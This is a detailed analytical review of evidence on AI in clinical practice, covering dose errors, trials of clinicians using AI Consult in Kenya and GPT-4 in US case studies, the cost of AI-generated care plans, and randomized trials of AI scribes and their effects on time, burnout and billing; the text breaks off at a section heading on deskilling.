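A dose is easier to mark right or wrong than a management plan. In *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (29 October 2026), Hughes reported on research by Doximity in which the company's new dose verification tool outperformed general-purpose models, which Doximity describes as rife with errors. Hughes calls the research the company's latest attempt to stand out as the major AI companies move into healthcare.

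Doximity had a conflict of interest, because it ran the test and sells the winning product. The test also compared a product built for checking doses with general-purpose models, and a specialized product should win that comparison. The errors are still real, though, and a physician who uses ChatGPT for doses has reason to take the warning seriously.

How alarming the result is depends on what counts as a dangerous dose. If the man with atrial fibrillation had no mechanical valve, he would get the full dose of apixaban under the US label and half of it under the European one. A grader using the US label would mark the European dose as wrong. That dose might leave him less protected against a stroke, but few physicians would consider it as dangerous as a tenfold overdose of a chemotherapy drug. A single percentage for "wrong doses" would count both errors equally.

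Clinical answer tools get doses wrong too. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study that found misread research and one dangerously high dose in OpenEvidence's answers about medications. This example shows that such errors happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

### How many wrong answers go unnoticed

No single error rate follows from these tests, because each defined an error differently. A hypothetical rate of 2% is enough to show what a small percentage means in daily work. A physician who asks 20 questions on each of 21 working days gets 420 answers a month, of which

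$$420\times 0.02=8.4$$

are wrong. That is about two a week. The average physician on OpenEvidence asks far fewer questions, 37 in an active month, and would get a wrong answer about every six weeks at the same rate.

In Doximity's November survey, three in four physicians had caught an error. This can't reveal how many they missed. Suppose that the physician with 420 answers a month notices only one wrong answer in six. The chance of catching at least one during the month is then

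$$1-\left(1-0.02\times\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^{420}\approx 0.75.$$

Three in four such physicians could truthfully report after one month that they had caught an error, and on average each of them would have missed seven. Other assumptions lead to the same survey result:

| Error rate | Share of wrong answers noticed | Wrong answers a month | Missed a month | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
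| 0.33% | All | 1.4 | 0 | 75% |
| 2% | One in six | 8.4 | 7 | 75% |
| 10% | One in thirty | 42 | About 41 | 75% |

The survey result depends only on the error rate multiplied by the share of errors noticed, and this product is the same in every row. Asking physicians how many errors they had caught would improve the estimate of the product, but it still couldn't separate the two factors.

Physicians may well notice only a small share of the errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), an emergency physician's review of recent studies, concludes that physicians often miss errors in medical information written by AI.

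## Trials of physicians deciding with AI

An AI tool's effect on patients depends partly on whether physicians use its correct answers and catch its wrong ones. To study this, researchers give the tool to some clinicians, withhold it from others and compare their decisions. The early trials used written cases. Since 2025 there have also been studies with real patients, including two large ones in Kenya.

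### Written cases

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran the best-known early trials in the United States. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), they gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others had only their usual resources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers wrote, scored 92%.

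The physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that did much better than they did. Some may have asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case, and others may have dismissed it when it disagreed with them. But written cases also favor the model, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out the facts that matter. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 models. They did increasingly well with comprehensive information but were still poor at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking, as it is for physicians at the start of most visits.

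The team's next trial, in 2025, tested management decisions, such as which tests to order, whether to start a drug and how to weigh the risks. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 67 fully trained physicians and 25 residents worked through five complex cases based on real patients. This time the physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it. The diagnosis trial therefore supports the popular claim that AI does better without a physician, but the management trial does not. Mitchell (2025) adds in *Better Together* that physicians with GPT-4 spent more time on each case, which may explain part of their gain.

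Newer models do better still on such tests. DHInsights's *AI vs. physicians* (2026) reports that a language model outperformed both physicians and older models in several ways in a study in *Science*. The study called for prospective trials, which follow patients from the time of treatment onwards, and did not conclude that AI is ready to replace physicians.

### How AI Consult interrupts, or doesn't

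Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised internship. Clinical officers are not physicians, so results from Penda are an imperfect guide to what US physicians would do with the same tool.

In 2024, Penda gave its officers a button that sent the patient's record to a language model for comments. They used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, came in January 2025 and runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and information about Penda's clinics.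 The response arrives in under three seconds on average.

Each answer is green, yellow, or red. Green puts a check mark on the screen. Yellow shows a bell, which the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer doesn't have to change anything. In one case, a red alert led an officer to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Setting the threshold for red alerts took a lot of work. In early tests, the tool raised them too often over missing details in the patient's history. Officers who see too many alerts start to ignore all of them, so Penda made the rule for those details more lenient. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still trigger a red alert.

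### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues count 39,849 visits in the study, but their two groups add up to 39,579. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

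These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also give the number needed to treat (NNT), which here means the number of visits with AI Consult for each error avoided. Together, the two figures reveal how common errors were without the tool:

$$\text{error rate without AI}=\frac{1}{\text{NNT}\times\text{relative reduction}}$$

The treatment error rate works out to 57% of visits without AI Consult (1/(13.9 × 0.127)) and about 49% with it. For diagnosis, the rate fell from about 35% to 29%. A treatment error rate above 50% suggests either that care was often poor or that the raters were strict. When two raters read the same notes, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was not far above chance (kappa 0.22).

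A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note had 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other group. An officer who gives a mother the right advice about her child's fever but doesn't record it will appear to have made an error. If a yellow bell reminds the officer to write it down, the error disappears from the data, though the child's care is the same. Fuller notes may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, since the raters also found fewer wrong medications in the AI group.

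The tool had little effect until Penda's managers promoted it. In the first month, officers with AI Consult left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as officers in the comparison group, for whom the software ran without showing its alerts. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Visits also became longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

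OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. But when Penda called patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could also be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

### What happened to the patients

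A separate team then ran a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

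The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know each patient's group collected the information by telephone, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

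On those raw figures, patients did very slightly worse with AI Consult. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, they did somewhat better, with 23% lower odds of failure (adjusted odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1 (no effect).

The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. In a hypothetical trial with two clinics, treatment fails at the first for 4% of patients without AI and 3% with it, and at the second for 1% without AI and 0.75% with it. If the first clinic has 1,000 AI patients and 400 others, and the second has 400 and 1,000, the overall failure rates are 2.4% with AI and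 1.9% without, although AI reduced failures at both clinics. In the real trial, the estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics.

The adjusted result corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was too small to confirm a benefit of that size, because Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group, for failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, is

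$$n=1.5\times\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The factor of 1.5, taken from the trial, allows for the similarity between patients of the same clinician. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5%, or five fewer per 1,000, would take about 16,000 patients in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

The expert panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and again rated those written with AI Consult higher, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But counts of what officers did about particular conditions showed no such improvement.

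| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors in notes (2025 study) | 57% | 49% | Yes |
| Diagnostic errors in notes (2025 study) | 35% | 29% | Yes |
| Feverish patients given antibiotics (trial) | 79% | 76% | No |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure (trial) | 5.5% | 4.7% | No |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (trial) | 2.0% | 2.2% | No |

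The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) somewhat overstates the result. Raters who read the notes judged the decisions to be better, but the effect on prescribing and patients was too small to detect.

A study in Nigeria found a similar gap. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were very satisfied with the advice. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. This is a reason for caution about any study that judges AI advice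 from written records alone, including the 2025 study at Penda.

The Kenyan trial may also have understated what AI can do. Penda already audited its officers' work, so there was less to improve. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult until the week before and may have remembered what they had learned from it. And GPT-4o is much weaker than the models of late 2026.

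Two weeks is also too short to reveal some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognize a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent the child home and the defect had caused no trouble within 14 days, the case would have counted as a success in the trial.

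### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

The trial's experts reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore followed at least 723 of the 918 safe and appropriate alerts only partly or not at all. The experts considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions unjustified.

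In the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups were not yet working reliably. A young adult with chest pain also died. The software had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running silently and the clinician did not have access to it.

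The usual problem at Penda was too little trust in the AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) examines the opposite problem, too much trust. Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, who could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, to diagnose six written cases. To measure automation bias, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. Physicians who received only sound recommendations scored about 85% on average, and the others about 73%.

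That is a loss of 12 points over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the affected ones was about 24 points. These physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training didn't fully protect them from the errors, and it is unknown whether it helped, because the trial had no untrained group.

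The trial compared bad AI advice with good AI advice and had no group without AI, so it could not establish that wrong advice makes physicians perform worse than they would alone. Some physicians in the error group may only have missed out on help that the others received.

Wrong advice was also far more common in this trial than it usually is in practice. If 2% of a tool's answers are wrong and each wrong answer lowers accuracy by 24 points, the average loss is about half a point, and a modest benefit from the correct answers would outweigh it. In Nairobi, good red alerts outnumbered bad ones by about 22 to one, so an officer who obeyed every alert would probably have made better decisions overall than the officers in the trial did. But that officer would also have obeyed the 42 bad alerts, and one of those could do more harm than many good ones prevent. Penda's coaching and the training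 of Qazi's physicians both tried to change how clinicians respond to AI, but neither study shows how to get them to follow good advice more often without also following more bad advice.

### Plans that cost three times as much

Safe advice can also be excessive. In October 2026, *NEJM AI* published a study by Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues that compared the cost of AI's and physicians' plans. They tested 24 AI systems on 200 notes from real US outpatient and emergency visits, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). Each system read the patient's information and wrote its own plan. Other language models extracted the orders from the AI's and the treating physician's plans, and the researchers priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. The cost of a plan is the sum of these prices, averaged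 over the visits.

TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that the 20 general-purpose models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 for physicians' plans. The averages for individual models ranged from $209 to $599. These totals consist of the costs of tests and referrals.

| Average per visit | Physicians | AI | Difference |
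|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 | $105 |
| Referrals | $26 | $138 | $112 |
| Total | $97 | $314 | $217 |

Physicians ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits. The AI systems recommended tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system, according to TechTarget's figures. Stanford Health Policy's statement that "every AI system recommended testing" in those visits therefore means that each system did so in some of them. The most common additions were routine blood tests, such as a blood count, cholesterol and thyroid hormone. Medicare pays less than $20 for each of these, so scans and other expensive tests must account for much of the extra $105.

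The systems built for medicine were no more restrained than the general-purpose models. Telling the models to be cost-conscious narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Healio (2024) had already reported that ChatGPT recommended unnecessary x-rays and antibiotics for emergency patients more often than physicians did. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of decisions about how much care a patient needs, found that most models escalate care unnecessarily more often than physicians do.

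A costlier plan could still be better. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans included orders that clinical guidelines support and the physician had left out, and for those patients $97 may have been too little to spend. The study used the physicians' plans for comparison, but it did not establish that they were right or follow the patients to see whose plan would have worked better.

On the other hand, an unnecessary test costs more than its price. Laboratories usually set the normal range of a blood value so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. If a healthy person has 20 independent values measured, the chance that at least one looks abnormal is

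$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

An abnormal test result can lead to more tests, a worried patient and sometimes a risky procedure. Unlike the AI, which had only the text, the physician who ordered nothing had examined the patient and could see, for instance, that a child with a cold was playing happily. The physician could also plan to check again in a week. Aran and colleagues compare the models' behavior to defensive medicine, in which physicians order tests mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

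The notes come from MTSamples, a public collection, so the models may have seen some of them in training together with the physicians' plans. That would have made the models' plans more like the physicians', so it can't explain the gap. The way the researchers asked may explain some of it, because a model asked to write a whole plan is likely to include anything that might be useful. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports on an Israeli study that tested whether models recognize when a test isn't needed. According to Guetta (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site ynet, six models did so in most scenarios but did worse where medical experts disagree. Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, warned that a user can eventually persuade the models to change their answers. The study did not test how they respond to a patient who insists on a test.

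The $314 is the cost of plans that nobody edited, so it doesn't show that physicians who use AI order three times as much. In the Nairobi trial, where officers made the final decisions, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with AI Consult, while running the model cost 4 cents. Spending on most other kinds of medication was about the same. Clinicians there ignored much of the AI's good advice, and physicians in a US hospital who ignored advice as often would avoid ordering many unnecessary blood tests.

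### "Much better informed than any doctor"

On 29 September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit in Washington that a second opinion from AI can be "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Littrell (2026) reports the event and the reaction in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*. Kennedy argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which AI can read but a physician with six minutes per visit can't. He also said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Felipe Millon, who heads OpenAI's sales to governments, said much the same at the summit, which OpenAI helped sponsor.

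The AMA and five specialty societies representing family physicians, pediatricians, obstetricians, internists and surgeons replied the next day without naming anyone. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". In their view, physicians judge each patient in context and take responsibility for the result, and AI should support that work.

Kennedy has a point about general medical knowledge. Language models have outscored physicians on written cases since 2024, and no physician can remember as much of the literature. But AI's information about a particular patient is limited to what someone has entered. If nobody mentions that the man with atrial fibrillation has a mechanical heart valve, AI's second opinion will be wrong, however good its information on anticoagulants. A model given the whole record might find the valve on page 700, which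 is the best argument for Kennedy's view. None of these trials tested that, since AI Consult used the officer's notes on the current visit and the models in the cost study used a single note.

The claim that treating patients without AI is malpractice is much weaker. If it were negligent, patients in the control group in Nairobi should have done clearly worse, and they didn't. A newer model might produce a larger difference, but nobody has shown that in a trial. The claim also has a legal problem. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told an interviewer in February that a physician who departs from the accepted standard of care on AI's advice, with a bad result, has by definition violated that standard. He expects AI to become the standard of care eventually.

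The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla go further than Kennedy. In September, they wrote in *JAMA* that for the intellectual parts of medicine, care by AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) had raised the same possibility in August, citing studies in which models beat physicians at diagnosis and choosing treatment. The 92% that GPT-4 scored alone in 2024 and the 716 unjustified decisions in Nairobi support this view. But in the 2025 management trial, physicians with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone, and in the cost study the unedited AI plans cost more. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies Emanuel and Khosla relied on were simulations. That objection also applies to Goh's trials, and none of the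 trials described here let AI treat real patients alone.

Physicians' groups have good reason to say that AI's advice needs a clinician's judgment, but the trials offer less evidence that this judgment is good. Clinical officers overrode sound alerts far more often than was justified, and Qazi's physicians accepted errors that they had trained to look for. US physicians might do better, though their results with GPT-4 in 2024 are not encouraging. As for trust, patients in Nairobi were equally satisfied in both groups, but they never saw the tool's screen, so the trial didn't test how patients react when a cabinet secretary tells them that a machine knows more than their doctor.

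A trial that could settle more of this would need current models, US physicians and many patients. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that studying rare events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. Their own trial had a tenth of that number. It enrolled its first patient in April 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026, by which time its model was out of date.

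## Trials of AI scribes

AI scribes are easier to test with real patients than answer tools are, because researchers can time how long a physician spends on each note. Two US groups did this in randomized trials, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. Scribes also account for much of physicians' daily AI use (29% used voice-based documentation in the winter of 2025–26). They are meant to lighten the administrative workload, the benefit of AI that excited the most physicians (69%) in Doximity's March report.

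### From conversation to signed note

At Stanford, physicians record the visit with a phone app, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and software works out who said what. A language model then drafts a note with sections for the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The physician gets the draft within minutes, then edits and signs it.

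Errors can enter at every step. Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation comes to a visit with his wife. The physician listens to his chest and hears the click of his mechanical valve but doesn't mention it aloud, so the valve is missing from both the recording and the draft. The model might even write that his heart sounds were normal, because such notes usually include that sentence. If his wife mentions that she stopped taking her own blood thinner in March, and the software mixes up the speakers, the note will record that he stopped taking his. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the same kinds of error (omissions, misread context and incorrect additions) and adds that researchers still need to study how well scribes handle different accents.

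The main safeguard is the physician's edit, which depends on how well the physician remembers the visit. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that some tools don't keep the recording or transcript, which makes later checks difficult. Any error the physician misses becomes part of a signed medical record. In *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, Shryock (2026) warns physicians that lawyers and auditors are starting to read these notes closely.

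### Minutes saved per day

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered about 72,000 visits. UCLA and the National Institutes of Health paid for it.

Physicians with Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. That is 41 seconds, but the control group also became 18 seconds faster without any scribe, so Nabla's own effect was about 23 seconds. For a physician with 20 visits a day, this comes to

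$$20\times 23\ \text{seconds}=460\ \text{seconds}\approx 8\ \text{minutes}.$$

The estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from about 2 to 15 minutes. DAX saved only 5 seconds per note compared with the control group (EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*). That is less than 2 minutes a day and could be due to chance.

These averages include many visits without a scribe, since physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of their visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only in the visits where physicians used it, it saved about 78 seconds in each (23/0.295). Using it in all 20 visits would then save 26 minutes a day. That estimate is probably too high, because physicians may have picked the visits that suited the scribe best.

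The University of Wisconsin trial had fewer participants, but they used their scribe much more. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports on 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Over 24 weeks, all 66 received a scribe called Abridge, in three groups that started at different times, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The trial covered more than 71,000 notes, and the typical clinician used Abridge for 71% of their own. The university's hospital system and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial, and Abridge contributed no money.

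*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reported that documentation time fell by 22 minutes (0.36 hours) per eight-hour day. The reduction was 20 minutes after Afshar and Baumann removed some extreme values created by their data processing. In a day with 20 visits, that is about a minute per visit.

Heavier use could explain most of the difference between the two trials. At 71% use, Nabla's saving of 78 seconds per visit would add up to about 18 minutes a day. But the product probably matters too, since UCLA's physicians used DAX slightly more than Nabla but saved less time with it. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at Duke tried two products in turn, and one saved more time than the other.

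A larger study in *JAMA* followed clinicians at five US hospitals for more than two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that some 1,800 clinicians who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation than about 6,770 who didn't. The clinicians weren't randomly assigned, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in more than half of their visits, and those who did saved three times as much documentation time.

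| Study | Scribe | Randomized? | Time saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA | Nabla | Yes | 8 minutes, with 20 visits |
| UCLA | DAX Copilot | Yes | Under 2 minutes, with 20 visits (could be chance) |
| Wisconsin | Abridge | Yes | 20–22 minutes, in an eight-hour day |
| Five US hospitals | Various | No | 16 minutes, in eight scheduled clinic hours |

Other published figures don't match these results. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reports a saving of 30 minutes a day for the Wisconsin trial, over a third more than the trial measured. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) puts the saving at only about two hours per physician per year. Even at DAX's saving of 5 seconds per note, a physician with 20 visits a day would save two hours in about 72 working days.

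The time saved also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot in which emergency physicians spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's note with Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. AI saves time for a physician who used to type every note, but it may add work for one who loses a human scribe.

### Less burnout, even without faster notes

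Physicians in both UCLA scribe groups improved on a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, scored from 10 to 50. Compared with the control group, those with DAX gained 2.8 points and those with Nabla 2.7. Perceived task load also fell, by 40 points out of 400 with DAX and 32 with Nabla. DAX helped at least as much as Nabla on both measures, even though it saved almost no measurable time and Nabla did save time.

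In Wisconsin, burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion dropped from 56% to 35%. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers had split the usual 0.05 threshold between two main outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025.

Time savings alone probably don't explain the relief. The *JAMA* study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said much the same about the modest savings at the five hospitals. One plausible explanation is that a physician with a scribe doesn't have to type and listen at once, or keep the details of eight visits in mind until the evening. In interviews, Wisconsin patients described their clinicians as more attentive.

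Another possible explanation for the benefit is that everyone in these trials knew who had a scribe. Physicians who hoped for one may have reported feeling better simply because they got it, or worse because they didn't. In Wisconsin, only clinicians willing to use the technology could take part. The benefit there showed no clear sign of fading over the 24-week trial, which is evidence against a pure novelty effect, but the trial was too short to show whether the benefit would last for years.

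### Errors in the drafts

UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common inaccuracies. A wrong pronoun is often harmless, but it can make a mother's stroke look like the patient's. The trial recorded one mild safety event.

As in the Doximity survey, these ratings reflect only the errors that physicians noticed. Physicians who sign drafts after a quick glance will save the most time but also miss the most errors. With Nabla, spending another 23 seconds checking each note would eliminate the time saved.

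Besides relying on physicians to find errors, the Wisconsin team graded 7,966 notes, apparently with a language model as the judge. The average score was 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.6 for thoroughness. Accuracy varied more from note to note than any other quality the team reported. With an average so close to the maximum, that much variation means that a minority of notes scored far lower.

### What physicians say they gain

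Three in four AI users in Doximity's March report said AI had reduced their administrative burden, and 36% said it had already cut their "pajama time", the work they do at home in the evening. On average, physicians thought AI could cut pajama time by 48%.

The measurements offer little support for a cut of that size. Adopters in the *JAMA* study spent about as much time in the electronic record outside working hours as other clinicians did. In Wisconsin, after-hours work fell by about 11 minutes a day when the researchers excluded extreme values, and even that drop could be due to chance.

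About two-thirds of physicians thought that AI could free up one to five hours a week for patient care, which is closer to the evidence. Over five days, the savings in the table add up to about 40 minutes with Nabla, 80 minutes in the *JAMA* study and nearly two hours in Wisconsin. The last two are near the bottom of the one-to-five-hour range, though nobody has shown that the time went to patients.

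Part of the gap comes from the survey question. A physician who saves two minutes a day can truthfully report a reduced burden, and the question covered all uses of AI, including writing letters to insurers. Doximity's compensation report asked more directly whether AI was reducing physicians' workload. Only 26% of those in their thirties said yes, as did 14% of those in their sixties, according to Becker's ASC Review. These percentages include physicians who don't use AI, but about two-thirds of respondents used it at least weekly, so non-users can't account for most of the difference.

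Physicians also have no control group when they judge their own time savings. At UCLA, notes got 41 seconds faster over two months with Nabla, but the control group's notes got 18 seconds faster without a scribe. A physician using Nabla might have credited it with the full 41 seconds. Averages also hide large differences between physicians. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one physician reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another called the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated."

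Finally, "burden" may describe effort better than it describes time. If so, the physicians with DAX would have been right to say that their work felt easier, even though it took almost as long.

### Who gets the saved time

If AI saved them time, 75% of physicians in the March report would like to use some of it for their personal lives, and only 19% would like to take on new patients. Their employers may want them to use the time for more work. According to Hughes, a fifth of physicians in the compensation report are already expected to be more productive because of AI, and 42% worry that they will be.

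So far, scribes have led to few extra visits. Adopters in the *JAMA* study saw half a patient more per week, which would take perhaps 10 to 15 of the 80 minutes they saved. But one additional 20-minute visit a day would take more time than Nabla or the scribes in the *JAMA* study saved, and about as much as Abridge saved.

Physicians disagree about what should happen to their pay. In the compensation report, 44% said that physicians should be the main financial beneficiaries if AI lets them do more clinical work in the same time, as did half of primary care physicians. On a separate question, about a service that takes much less time and effort thanks to AI, 43% said that pay should stay the same and 36% that it should change (Advisory Board, 2026). Physicians would also benefit from AI if they kept the same fee for less work. A change could mean a cut, because Medicare bases its fees partly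 on the time and effort a service requires.

Health systems also gain. Afshar and Baumann report that Wisconsin's health system cut the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco with 867 who didn't. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, which Medicare uses to set the price of a service. The increase was worth $3,044 a year per physician, and insurers did not deny more of the adopters' claims.

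Adopters also had 0.8 more visits a week. UCSF reports increases of 5.8% in units and 2.8% in visits, so roughly half of the extra billing came from billing more units per visit. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether physicians were providing more care, recording it more accurately or exaggerating it.

A scribe can raise the charge for a visit without anyone exaggerating, because US clinics bill office visits at levels up to 5 and a fuller note can justify a higher level. HIT Consultant reports that McLeod Health, a health system, gained $1,004 per clinician per month with a scribe called Suki as its billing shifted from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. That is about four times the gain at UCSF, but it comes from a case study of one vendor's customer. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders scored how well diagnosis codes matched the notes. The average was 6.9 out of 10 for notes drafted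 by Abridge and 5.9 for notes clinicians wrote themselves. This supports the vendors' argument that scribes correct earlier under-billing, although a code can match a wrong note.

Insurers see the same shift as a cost. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents many health insurers, estimates that AI billing tools cost it about $942 million over two years without a matching increase in treatment (LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). That figure covers AI coding software as well as scribes, and insurers have an interest in a high estimate. Still, insurers pay more when visits are billed at a higher level, even if the billing is accurate, and patients and employers eventually pay for it through premiums.

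PHTI reports that some insurers have responded with across-the-board downcoding, which means paying for visits at a lower level than the clinic billed. Physicians who don't use a scribe are also affected, and could lose income because other physicians' scribes have changed billing.

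## The colonoscopy study and the fear of losing skills

The worry about trainees in Doximity's November survey concerns skills that patients depend on, such as diagnosing illness or choosing a drug, rather than typing, which an AI scribe takes over and few physicians would mind losing. AI could harm these clinical skills in three ways. An experienced physician could lose a skill through lack of practice, and a trainee who always has AI at hand might never learn it. A physician who still has the skill could also develop a bad habit, such as searching a scan less carefully because the software is searching too. A bad habit may disappear soon after the physician notices it, but a resident who never learned to diagnose has no earlier skill to recover.

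### Whose skills physicians worry about

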